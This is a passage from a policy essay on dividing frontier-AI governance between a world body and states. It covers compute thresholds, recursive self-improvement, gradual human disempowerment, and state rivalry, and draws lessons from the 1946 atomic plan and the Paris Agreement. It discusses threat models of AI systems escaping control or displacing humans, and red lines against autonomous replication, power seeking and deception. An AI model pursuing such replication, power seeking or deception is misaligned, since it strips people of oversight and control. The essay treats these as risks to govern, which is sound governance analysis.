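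Suppose an ordinary answer takes 10¹⁵ operations. The data centre above could then give 40,000 answers a second, or four a second if it used 10,000 times as many operations on each. A government could switch from one to the other without training anything, so the world body would see no new training run.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that the gains from running a model with more computation can level off, and that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. Getting past such a plateau takes a lot of research. But the paper also cites a case in which computation rose 10,000-fold without the gains leveling off.

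*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests two thresholds as a possible fix. One would cover every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The other would cover models above perhaps 10²⁴ if their developers had also trained them to benefit from heavy computation when used. This seems sensible, but 10²⁴ is a twentieth of what GPT-4's training needed, so the second threshold would bring far more models under global rules and leave less to states.

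### AI that speeds up AI research

A program that writes software is an ordinary tool at a bank in Nairobi, but at a frontier developer it helps build the next frontier system. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems would do most of the work of improving AI systems.

The strength of this link depends on how much of the research AI can do. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

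1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

With AI working ten times as fast as people, the results are:

| Share of research that AI does | Speed-up | Time for what used to take a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 6.6 months |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 2.3 months |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 1.3 months |

AI speeds up research only modestly while people still do half the work, because they hold up the rest. The speedup grows quickly once people do only a tenth. Real gains would probably be smaller, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

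A risk ceiling that applies to each project separately allows the total risk to grow as research speeds up. If developers start one project a year, each with a risk of one in 10,000, the total risk over ten years is about one in 1,000. If AI lets them start five such projects a year, the total is about one in 200, even though every project is within the ceiling. The world constituency would do better to cap the total risk over a period.

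Regulators could weaken the link by making rules for frontier developers but not for the tools. The Nairobi bank could keep using its coding program, while the developer would have to keep people in charge of its research. Such a rule would be hard to define, because AI assistance ranges gradually from completing a line of code to planning a whole experiment. A strict version would also slow the safety research that reduces the risk.

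Jedlička criticises a model of runaway self-improvement that assumes no outside disruption except limited resources. He thinks progress in the real world would very likely be hindered. If he is right, rules would affect this link, since a rule is one kind of outside disruption.

### How ordinary uses could add up

The arguments so far leave most of local deployment with states, because they concern a few developers, the biggest models and the largest data centres. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to catastrophe that runs through banks, offices and ministries. Their argument has six steps:

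1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human wants fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them, by voting and shopping, and partly because they can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose much of their influence.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will chase the rewards more effectively.
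5. The systems affect one another, so a company that grows rich from AI can use its money to change the law.
6. Together, these changes could leave people unable to influence what happens to them, and eventually unable to feed themselves.

Governments funded by taxes on their citizens have a reason to educate and listen to them. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, every government might come to resemble an oil state. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, so a government that replaced them with machines would also lose that check on its power.

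Humanity could gradually cede control to AI without any AI system disobeying anyone. A national government might have good reasons to permit each step, such as cheaper services or less corruption. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could plausibly be extinction. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate is a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control in a way that ends in extinction.

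Kasirzadeh (2024) raises a similar worry in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts decisive risk, in which one superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. In her imagined 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake news has destroyed public trust, and hackers control large numbers of insecure household devices. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. In her scenario, failures set off other failures, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account the economy might look healthy to the end.

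This threatens the proposal because it applies the argument against host states to every country. Suppose that handing the whole world economy to AI carried a 10% risk of extinction, and that the risk grew in proportion to the share handed over. A country with a thousandth of the world economy, roughly Kenya's share, would add a risk of one in 10,000 by handing over its whole economy, equal to the entire ceiling in the running case. Kenyans would get the extra income, but more than 99% of the 800,000 expected deaths would be in other countries.

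In Kasirzadeh's account, the risk from automation has tipping points. The first hundred countries to automate might add no risk and the next one a great deal, and nobody could say in advance which country that would be. If the risk instead grew in proportion to automation, the world body could give each country a quota, as climate negotiators have tried to do with carbon.

### Would people let it happen?

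Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But these connections better explain how a crisis spreads than why nobody would recover from it. Her definition of existential risk also includes an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects, so a ceiling that covers only extinction would leave out many of the disasters she has in mind.

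She also answers the objection that nobody can forecast so many interacting harms. She thinks their complexity is a reason to monitor them closely. That is a fair defence of monitoring, but setting a ceiling requires an estimate of the risk. A panel that struggled to estimate the danger of one training run would have even less evidence for estimating these combined risks.

Jedlička's objections are more serious. He argues that both accounts include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow things down, chiefly people's resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters have already bargained for limits on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did. He also objects that Kulveit and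 colleagues assume AI will spread fairly uniformly across the world. The European Union's protections for workers might absorb much of the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that people who resist the pressure to automate will lose out to those who don't, and they think AI could let governments stop protests before they begin. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. But workers in many countries can now vote, which the machine-breakers could not, and national laws could have the lasting effect that machine-breaking often lacked.

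One argument for national control is that countries can learn from each other's different choices. If Kenya automated its ministries and France did not, Kenyans could see the difference and change course. But this only works if France can hold back without too great an economic loss. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the strongest economies may end up in the states whose people have the least power. They therefore think limits on AI's influence need international coordination.

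Accumulation is the most speculative of the links, and no one has shown that it leads to extinction. It would also weaken the proposal the most, because a world body trying to prevent it directly would have to regulate nearly everything.

A lighter arrangement might be enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream, in how societies adopt AI and meet people's economic needs. National governments already do most of this work. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development and a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data, as financial regulators do to track risks to the whole banking system.

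Kulveit and colleagues suggest what the bodies might measure, including the share of national income that goes to workers, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Each country could then run its own hospitals and offices but would have to report such figures, and a sharp fall in workers' share across many countries would be a reason for governments to meet. This would keep most of the proposal's division of decisions, but with a warning system instead of a ceiling.

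### Rivalry between states

Gains in health and gains in power have different effects abroad. Nobody in China is worse off if American hospitals cure more patients, but China is less safe if the American army gets better drones. Kulveit and colleagues expect that countries relying on people for defence, economic development or regulation will fall behind countries that hand more of this work to AI.

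An example shows how much this matters for the risk ceiling. Two states each choose whether to develop AI fast or carefully. Each state that develops fast gains 2 but adds a risk that lowers each state's payoff by 4. If only one state is fast, it gains a further 3 from being ahead and the other loses 3 from being behind. State A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
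| A is careful | 0, 0 | −7, 1 |
| A is fast | 1, −7 | −6, −6 |

A and B each do better by being fast, whatever the other does, so each gets −6 when both could have had 0. In this example, the race comes entirely from rivalry, the 3 points a state gains by being ahead or loses by being behind. Without those points, being fast gets a state −2 instead of 0 if the other is careful, and −6 instead of −4 if the other is fast, so both choose to be careful.

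The link is strong between the United States and China, and much weaker between Kenya and Peru, or between any two countries' hospitals. Jedlička notes that the American administration regards its AI industry as critical to military dominance, and that China's government spends heavily on AI research, partly for military ends. A ceiling that bound both rivals would leave each better off if each could check that the other was complying. But they would still compete in their use of existing systems, which the proposal leaves to states, and an army can gain a great deal from models well under the ceiling.

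### Capping computing power

Miotti's plan comes closest to drawing the border by computing power. It has two thresholds and an international institution called the Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium, or MAGIC. Only MAGIC could develop AI above the higher threshold, which he would initially set at 10²⁴ operations. Between the two thresholds, a company would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the extinction risk was acceptably low. MAGIC would leave developers below the lower threshold alone. Planners tried a comparable sorting of nuclear work into "safe" and "dangerous" in 1946.

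The cap would deal well with harm that occurs before deployment, because it applies before training starts. It would also keep the most dangerous models from being published, though anyone could still publish a smaller one. If every major power joined, much of the race to build larger models would end. Miotti would use export controls on chips to pressure states that stayed out.

Miotti's border between world and national authority would move over time. He accepts that new techniques keep making systems more capable at a given level of computing power, so MAGIC would have to update its thresholds, probably by lowering them. Belfield, by contrast, expects thresholds to rise so that they catch only the few largest systems. If MAGIC cut its cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³, it would take over models that national governments had been regulating. Companies could also use AI to find more efficient methods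 below the cap, which would make a lower one necessary sooner.

Under Miotti's plan, MAGIC would enforce the cap on training, run the kill switch and help spread the benefits of safe systems around the world, so one institution would be involved in risk, release and benefit sharing. He also wants national regulators to practise shutdowns, for instance by having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. A clinic in Nairobi that relied on ChatGPT would lose it during a foreign government's drill.

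Miotti's demand for proof of safety might amount to a ban in practice. He compares it to American nuclear regulation, which allows a power plant to raise its neighbours' cancer risk by at most 0.1%. Nuclear engineers have methods for estimating such risks, but he admits that AI experts don't yet know how to show that a powerful system is safe.

### Banning superintelligence and keeping the rest

Other proposals draw the line by what a system can do. Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement. He would keep controllable tools that help with science and medicine. Companies would need one licence to develop a system and another to release it, and countries would shut out companies that failed basic safety requirements.

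This targets the link between AI use and AI research, and the early licence deals with harm during training. Aguirre calls on every country to enforce the rules itself, so Kenya could at least bar an offender from its market. But that would not stop a company whose host state chose not to act, and rivalry gives host states a reason not to.

Dangerous systems are also hard to separate from useful ones. Frontier systems are general-purpose, so the same model may help a doctor and speed up AI research. Narrower systems aren't always safer. Kasirzadeh describes an experiment in which a drug-discovery company tested whether its methods could design toxic chemicals related to the nerve agent VX. Such chemicals pose a danger of mass killing more than of extinction, but a ban on superintelligence would not address that danger.

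Accumulation would continue under such a ban. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows its instructions. Aguirre's controllable tools could replace clerks, police officers and tax inspectors as effectively as any other AI tools could.

### International red lines

A red line forbids a particular activity, regardless of who does it or how large their model is. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* reports that leading American and Chinese scientists agree on red lines against autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assisting weapons development, cyberattacks and deception.

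Red lines avoid the main problem with compute thresholds, because a small model that uses heavy computation to attack a power grid crosses the line just as a large one does. They can also apply during training, testing and use. They would suit the proposal well because they would leave states free to decide everything short of the line.

Capability thresholds are useful only if someone notices when a system crosses them. A test can show that a system is able to copy itself only after that system exists. The Future of Life Institute found no existing international initiative that covers compliance mechanisms. In September 2026, world leaders including Kenya's president, William Ruto, signed a call asking United Nations members to explore an institution that could verify standards and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. But the call is not binding and doesn't say what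 the thresholds are, and neither the United States nor China was among its original signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). A meeting held after a system crossed a threshold would also be late if the danger developed quickly.

Red lines against cyberattacks and weapons would restrict local deployment, since armies and intelligence agencies are the most likely to want AI for both. Rival countries would therefore resist the lines that matter most to them. Red lines would also miss harm that builds up from many ordinary uses, because each use is harmless on its own.

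The table compares the three kinds of proposal. It assumes that governments enforce each one.

| Link | How strong | What could loosen it | Compute cap | Ban on superintelligence | Red lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm before deployment | Strong | Checks before and during training | Cuts it | Cuts it, if licences come before training | Cut it in part, if someone notices the breach |
| Open release | Very strong and irreversible | World control over publishing dangerous models | Cuts it for the largest models | Cuts it for banned systems | Leave it |
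| Shared chips and computation at the time of use | Strong | Usage reports, and a lower threshold for some models | Leaves it, and needs constant monitoring | Leaves it | Avoid it, because model size doesn't matter |
| AI used for AI research | Modest at first, strong once AI does most of the work | Rules for developers instead of tools | Leaves it below the cap | Cuts it | Cut it, if governments can define it |
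| Accumulation of ordinary uses | Uncertain | National monitoring with shared data | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leave it |
| Rivalry between states | Strong between the United States and China, weak for most others | Limits that rivals can check | Cuts it for large training runs, if all major powers join | Leaves it, unless all host states take part | Leave it |

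## Earlier divisions between international and national control

Governments have tried before to split control of a worldwide danger between an international body and individual states. In 1946 advisers to the American government proposed dividing atomic energy by activity, with dangerous work going to an international authority and safe work staying with nations and firms. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries instead set a limit on global warming together, and each then decides how much to contribute. The proposal for frontier AI sets a numerical ceiling for the whole world, as the Paris Agreement does, but it also forbids particular projects, as the atomic plan would have.

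### The plan of 1946

In January 1946, the new United Nations created a commission on atomic energy. A committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, asked five consultants to write a plan to put to the commission. David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three businessmen. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) recommended creating an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority.

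*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* considered leaving atomic energy to nations and sending inspectors, but concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security while nations competed in this work. A nuclear reactor makes heat, which can generate electricity, and plutonium, which can go into a bomb. If a treaty let every country run reactors for power, inspectors would have to follow the plutonium and guess at each owner's intentions, while every government worried that its rivals were cheating.

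The consultants also rejected a total international monopoly, which they thought would be "hard to live under". They expected it to disrupt American industry and cause much of the same suspicion and deceit as inspection. People might then stop supporting the security measures that were the point of the plan. The consultants wanted plenty of research outside the agency, so that its own experts would stay in touch with industry and universities.

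### What counted as dangerous

The consultants' solution was to give the Authority a monopoly over dangerous activities only. An activity was dangerous if it helped to solve any one of the three main problems of making a bomb, either as it stood or after subtle alterations:

1. getting the raw materials;
2. producing plutonium or uranium-235, the materials that explode, in suitable quality and quantity;
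3. turning those materials into weapons.

One problem was enough. A uranium mine counted as dangerous even though nobody can make a bomb with a mine alone. Amounts of material too small to matter for a weapon were exempt. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* applied the test as follows:

| Activity | Who could do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority | Supplies the raw material |
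| Enriching uranium in the isotope 235 | The Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | The Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | Leads directly to weapons |
| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Anyone | No use for a bomb |
| Small research reactors | Nations and firms, under licence | Too little material, and of the wrong quality |
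| Power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts that make no new bomb material | Nations and firms, under licence and some supervision | Diverting the fuel would be slow and conspicuous |

The consultants admitted that power reactors were the most marginal of the safe activities. They estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

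The Authority would own the world's uranium and lease fuel to countries whose reactor designs it had approved. This would make cheating easier to spot, because any mine that the Authority had not opened would be illegal, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The consultants also thought that nobody could hide a programme running all the way from the mine to the bomb.

### Denaturing

The fuel in a safe reactor was a weak point, since uranium-235 and plutonium can also be used in bombs. The consultants relied on denaturing, which means mixing the fuel with another isotope of the same element. Uranium-235, for example, can be mixed with uranium-238, which makes up more than 99% of natural uranium. A reactor can run on the mixture, but nobody in 1946 knew how to make an effective bomb from it. Isotopes of an element differ in weight but behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemistry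 cannot separate them again. That takes a plant like the huge wartime one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, though not as large.

Some readers took this to mean that denaturing made atomic fuel harmless. On 9 April 1946 the Department of State (1946) released a clarification by twelve scientists who had worked on the bomb, including Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe. They wrote that a system of control based only on denaturing could not provide adequate safety. Processing enough fuel for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years if a separation plant had to be built first, and some months if one already existed. In some cases the denaturant would not prevent an explosion, though it would make the bomb much weaker.

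Denaturing was therefore useful only alongside the other controls, because it gained time only if the Authority could be fairly sure that nobody had a hidden separation plant.

The nearest equivalent in AI is training a model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it. This protection is much weaker, because anyone with suitable chips can retrain a published model, and that takes far less work than building a separation plant.

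### Safe reactors needed dangerous ones

Two of the consultants' findings complicate any attempt to separate safe work from dangerous work. The first is that safe power reactors would depend on the Authority's dangerous plants for fuel, because safe reactors would burn fissionable material without making any. The dangerous plants would also generate power as a by-product. The consultants calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor, so if the world wanted 10 million kilowatts of atomic power, the Authority would have to generate about half of it.

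National reactors would therefore have depended on the Authority. It would have had to decide whose reactors got fuel and at what price, where to put its own plants, and who could buy their electricity. The consultants listed these as hard questions and thought practical answers could be found. But even within its mandate, a body created to control bombs would have had a large influence on every country's power supply.

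Safe uses of AI can similarly depend on dangerous work. The system that reads X-rays in a Nairobi hospital may come from a frontier training project, so a world body that blocks the project also blocks the hospital's next upgrade. But a reactor uses up its fuel, while a model doesn't wear out and one training project can supply every hospital in the world, so AI would require far less dangerous work for each safe use.

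The same fact weakens control after the work is done. Nobody can cut off the users of a published model the way the Authority could have stopped refuelling a country that broke the rules.

### The line would not stay fixed

The consultants also found that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". Separation plants were enormous in 1946, but the consultants pointed out that no law of nature required this. A new method might also make denatured fuel explosive. They thought an agency that could not keep re-examining the line would not deserve confidence.

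This is why the consultants wanted the Authority to develop atomic energy as well as police it. An agency with only inspectors would soon know too little to recognise a new danger, and good scientists would not want to work there. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* even proposed that the Authority do research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if some new material became dangerous. The consultants left open how the Authority could take back an activity from nations if discoveries showed that it was no longer safe.

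Miotti's consortium for AI would have the same problem each time it lowered its limit on training compute. The 1946 remedy is also riskier for AI, because an agency that stayed at the forefront by building frontier AI would be running the kind of project whose danger it was supposed to limit.

### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position to the UN commission. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, Baruch combined the consultants' proposals with his own views and presented the result on 14 June 1946. He wanted punishment for violators to be certain, and he insisted that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months.

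Neither side moved much. On the last day of 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report that followed the American position, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In March 1947 the Security Council sent the problem back to the commission. A second report that September also led to no decision, and in May 1948 the negotiators reported a stalemate. In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and the talks stopped that November.

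Technical problems seem to have had little to do with the plan's failure. In 1946, a committee of scientists from the commission's member countries studied whether effective control was feasible and found nothing in the known science that ruled it out. The plan did have technical weaknesses, including its reliance on finding every useful uranium deposit. But no part of it ever operated, so these weaknesses could not have caused its failure.

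The political causes were much stronger. One was the order of concessions. The American plan would have transferred authority in stages, from mines to production plants and finally to explosives. Acheson's committee stressed that the United States did not have to stop making bombs at the start. The Soviet Union would therefore have admitted foreign geologists while the Americans were still armed, and trusted the Americans to disarm later. Under the Soviet proposal, the Americans would have given up their bombs first and trusted the Soviet Union to accept control later. As with the training run that both sides want, whichever side acted first needed some assurance that the other would keep its promise.

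The United States also seems to have misjudged its lead, and a government that expects a long monopoly has less reason to make concessions. When it forwarded the report, Acheson's committee wrote that early disclosures might save up to a year for a country able to build a bomb within five years, but it seriously doubted that any country other than Britain and Canada could do so. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about three and a half years later.

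Wu also blames American officials for relying too much on a technical plan and giving too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. The consultants had deliberately left it to the negotiators to work out how to get other countries to agree. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was working hard on its own bomb, and the Cold War was beginning. Probably no division of safe and dangerous work would have been acceptable to both governments.

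Nobody tried the consultants' division of control, so the plan's failure is little evidence of whether they drew the line in the right place. When most states later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, they accepted inspection of nationally run plants, which the consultants had thought could never be enough by itself.

The political starting point for AI looks worse in one respect. In 1946 the United States, which then had the only atomic weapons, proposed handing its most dangerous nuclear plants to an international body without a veto. Today it hosts more frontier AI development than any other country and rejects any global regulation of AI.

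### Where the atomic comparison fails

The consultants' rule applied to operations regardless of motive. This suits AI well, because a company with good intentions could still cause human extinction. But the rule worked on things people could see. The twelve scientists knew of no way to release atomic energy without uranium. Useful quantities of uranium came from relatively few places, and the plants that processed it were vast.

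Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, and regulators have based compute thresholds on them. But the same chips also serve ordinary users, so an unlicensed data centre would be a much less clear warning than an unlicensed mine. A thief can also copy a model over a network and leave the original in place, whereas stealing uranium requires physically removing it.

The 1946 test would also take too much away from states if applied to AI, because it judged a plant by what it could do after subtle alterations. A data centre that several African governments might share for their schools and hospitals would count as dangerous because it could also train a frontier model, so the world body would own it. The proposal promises to leave local deployment to those governments, but they would then depend on an international agency for the computers it runs on.

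Moving dangerous work to an international agency would also solve less of the problem for AI than for atomic energy. The consultants thought that atomic activities became far less dangerous once nations stopped competing in them, because the main danger was that a government would build bombs. Ending the competition would help with AI too, since developers would not have to hurry. But a jointly owned project could lose control of an AI system just as a private one could, and the system would be dangerous whoever owned it.

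### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement leaves countries in control of their own power plants, factories and forests. Its signatories committed to keeping the rise in average global temperature well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C, according to Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026). Each country must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, but decides what to promise, and no rule requires the pledges to add up to the goal.

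The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) measures the difference every year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. The latest came out on 21 October 2026. World emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints UNEP's summary, which compares the cuts countries have promised with the cuts the goal requires:

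| | Emissions in 2035, compared with 2025 | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Latest pledges, fully carried out | 11–15% lower | 2.6°C by 2100 if similar efforts continue |
| Path to below 2°C | 24% lower | Peak of 1.9°C |
| Path with the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C still available | 45% lower | Peak of 1.7–1.8°C, then about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100 |

The gap in 2035 is 6 billion tonnes for the 2°C path and 16 billion for the 1.5°C path, even if countries also carry out pledges that depend on conditions such as foreign finance. The larger gap is more than a quarter of the world's 2025 emissions. UNEP has concluded that the world can no longer avoid going past 1.5°C.

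Countries are also behind on their promises. Present policies lead to 2.8°C of warming, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The gap between policies and pledges shrank this year, but mainly because the United States left the agreement and UNEP stopped counting its pledge, which was unlikely to be kept. Removing that pledge made countries look more reliable without cutting any emissions.

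Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports a separate UN count that looks worse. The pledges of 154 countries would cut emissions by 6% by 2035, while the 1.5°C goal needs a cut of about 60% from 2019 levels by then. The two counts' percentages differ because they use different baselines and sets of countries, but both show a large gap.

### Why a shared goal leaves a gap

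Suppose ten equal countries each emit 10 tonnes. They agree that the total must fall from 100 tonnes to 60. Cutting one tonne costs a country 4, and each tonne cut anywhere is worth 1 to every country.

In an example with ten countries, cutting a tonne of emissions costs a country 4 and benefits every country by 1. A country that cuts a tonne alone loses 3, but if all ten cut a tonne, each is 6 better off. Every government can therefore sincerely support the goal while pledging as little as it can. If the goal is 40 tonnes and the pledges total 10, no country has broken a rule, and each can argue that the others should cut the missing 30.

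Over the past decade, 124 countries increased their emissions by a total of 7.2 billion tonnes, while 63 countries reduced theirs by 1.8 billion. Governments that cut emissions do so for reasons that include cheap solar power and public opinion.

National quotas would remove the ambiguity. If each of the ten countries had a quota of 6 tonnes, everyone could see which ones had missed it. Countries would still need a way to penalize those that did. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding targets, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was on course to miss its target.

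Countries are a long way from agreeing on quotas. At the climate summit in Antalya, which ended on 22 November 2026, they could not even reach consensus on guidance about what a national pledge should contain, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). The summit's general declaration failed too. Chatterjee and Kung blame the European Union for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels, but Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that Panama and the Marshall Islands also objected to the text.

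### Sharing out a risk budget

A ceiling on the risk of each AI project avoids this gap because it already works like a quota. If no project may carry a risk above one in 10,000, every developer knows its own limit and can't leave the shortfall to others.

But the world would need to cap total risk, because the risks of separate projects add up, and a cap would bring back the problem with Paris. Suppose the world sets a limit of one in 1,000 for the next ten years and lets host states choose their own shares. If American projects add up to a risk of 8 in 10,000 and Chinese projects to 7 in 10,000, the total is 15 in 10,000, which is 50% over the limit. Yet each country is under the limit on its own, so neither has broken the rules. The world body would need to give each host state a quota. It would then be deciding whose companies may build the most profitable systems, and so how the gains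 are divided.

### Where the climate comparison fails

Quotas for frontier AI would require fewer parties to agree than quotas for greenhouse gases. Almost every country emits greenhouse gases, but only a few host frontier developers, so negotiators would have to settle a handful of quotas instead of nearly two hundred.

In most other ways the climate comparison makes the AI problem look easier than it is. Scientists can measure warming and estimate emissions. UNEP's figure for 2025 has a margin of error of about 9% either way, which is precise enough to show that the pledges fall far short. No comparably reliable figure exists for extinction risk, so a government could choose whichever expert's estimate kept it under its quota. Nobody could publish a yearly risk gap that most governments would accept.

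Climate damage also builds up gradually. Five more years of emissions at the present rate would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. That is serious, and some of the damage, such as the loss of ice sheets, may be permanent. But governments can see the harm growing and can raise their pledges after a bad report. UNEP's lowest path allows warming to exceed 1.5°C and then return to it. This would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and UNEP is unsure whether that is possible.

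Partial success also helps more with climate change than with frontier AI. If countries fully delivered on today's inadequate pledges, warming in 2100 would be 2.6°C instead of 2.8°C, and people would be better off. If five of six frontier developers respected a risk ceiling, the world would run less risk than if none did, but the sixth could still cause human extinction. The other five might also lose ground to it and ask their governments to release them from the limit.

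Under the Paris Agreement, countries make pledges, measure their progress and pledge again. This method depends on people surviving their mistakes. For frontier AI, the world body would need the power to stop a project in time, and no body under the Paris Agreement has that power over a coal plant.

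## Benefit sharing as the price of restraint

Under the proposal for frontier AI, governments would negotiate what the host state gives the others, and the host state could refuse. This is much like the Paris Agreement, which lets each country choose its own contribution to a shared goal. There is a moral and a strategic argument against this approach to benefit sharing. The moral argument is that people who face a risk of death for someone else's profit have a claim on that profit, so the constituency that bears the risk should have a say in how the gains are shared. The strategic argument is that governments without frontier developers won't accept limits on AI, or help enforce them, unless they get something in return.

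These arguments imply different ways of dividing the money. The moral argument supports equal shares for the nurse in Nairobi, a farmer in Bolivia and a banker in Zurich, because everyone would die in an extinction. The strategic argument supports paying governments for whatever they could otherwise withhold. A Gulf state that could host a data centre for a developer trying to avoid regulators might receive a great deal, while Bolivia might receive almost nothing.

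### Paying people for a risk to their lives

Any payment for a risk of extinction has to come beforehand. Economists price small risks of death by looking at how much more people earn in dangerous jobs. If workers accept an extra $1,300 a year for a one-in-10,000 chance of dying at work, the implied value of a life is $13 million, roughly the figure American regulators use.

At that rate, a project with a one-in-10,000 risk would owe every person alive $1,300, or $10.4 trillion in total, about 9% of annual world output. The one-in-a-hundred project in the running case would owe about nine years of world output. No company could pay either amount. If frontier developers together took in $200 billion a year, an illustrative figure, and gave all of it away, each person would get $25 a year. This comparison leaves out what people gain from using AI, but it suggests that profits alone could not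 justify such a risk.

The sums are smaller if the price depends on income, as it does when economists derive it from wages. Kenyan income per head is roughly a fortieth of American income, so the nurse would get about $33 for the same risk. She would be paid less for risking her life because she is poor, and poor countries would become the cheapest places to buy agreement. Suppose a company needed a majority of the world's people to agree to raise the ceiling, and 4 billion of them would accept $33 each. It could buy their agreement for about $130 billion, and the other 4 billion would bear the risk unpaid.

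Medical research has a rule for a similar problem. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration tells the boards that review experiments on people not to count payments to volunteers as a benefit when they weigh the risks. People may take part for the money only after a board has judged the risk reasonable. A treaty that set an absolute maximum risk could likewise ignore any payment.

There is a better case for counting medicines than cash, because the nurse can sensibly accept some risk to her life for a treatment that would probably prolong it. The distinction isn't clean, since money buys vaccines too, but unlike a cure, cash only gives people a reason not to object to the project, rather than a reason to run it.

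The worker in the dangerous job also agreed to take it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asks why people shouldn't be free to do what they like to others as long as they compensate them. One of his answers is that full compensation only puts the victim back where she started, so the other party keeps all the gain. Suppose a project is worth 10 to a company and people would accept its risk for 4. If the company may go ahead without asking and compensate them afterward, it pays 4 and keeps 6. If it needs their permission, they can hold out for more, perhaps 7.

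A claim to a share of the gains, beyond compensation, therefore depends on the right to refuse. Under the proposal, the world constituency would already have that right, because it sets the ceiling. Its voters could make the medicines a condition of accepting a higher ceiling, without needing separate authority over benefit sharing.

The moral argument also needs more support for the step from having a claim to having a say in the decision. Someone hurt in a car crash has a claim to damages, but a court decides the amount. The driver doesn't decide it either, though, whereas the proposal comes close to giving the host state that power, since no sharing agreement can pass without its consent.

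### Who owes the money

The claim is harder to make against a state that gains little. Suppose an American company trains its next system in a poor country, which earns some rent and a few hundred jobs. If the debt comes from creating the risk, that country owes the nurse something because it could have turned the company away, just as a factory that loses money still has to pay for the river it poisons. If the debt comes from profiting, the country owes very little, and the company's shareholders owe most of it, wherever they live. Philosophers are divided in the same way over climate change, with some arguing that polluters should pay and others that beneficiaries should.

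It seems reasonable to hold the host state responsible for safety and to have whoever receives the income make the payments. A host state that earns almost nothing still has to stop a project above the ceiling, but it shouldn't have to pay for gains that went elsewhere.

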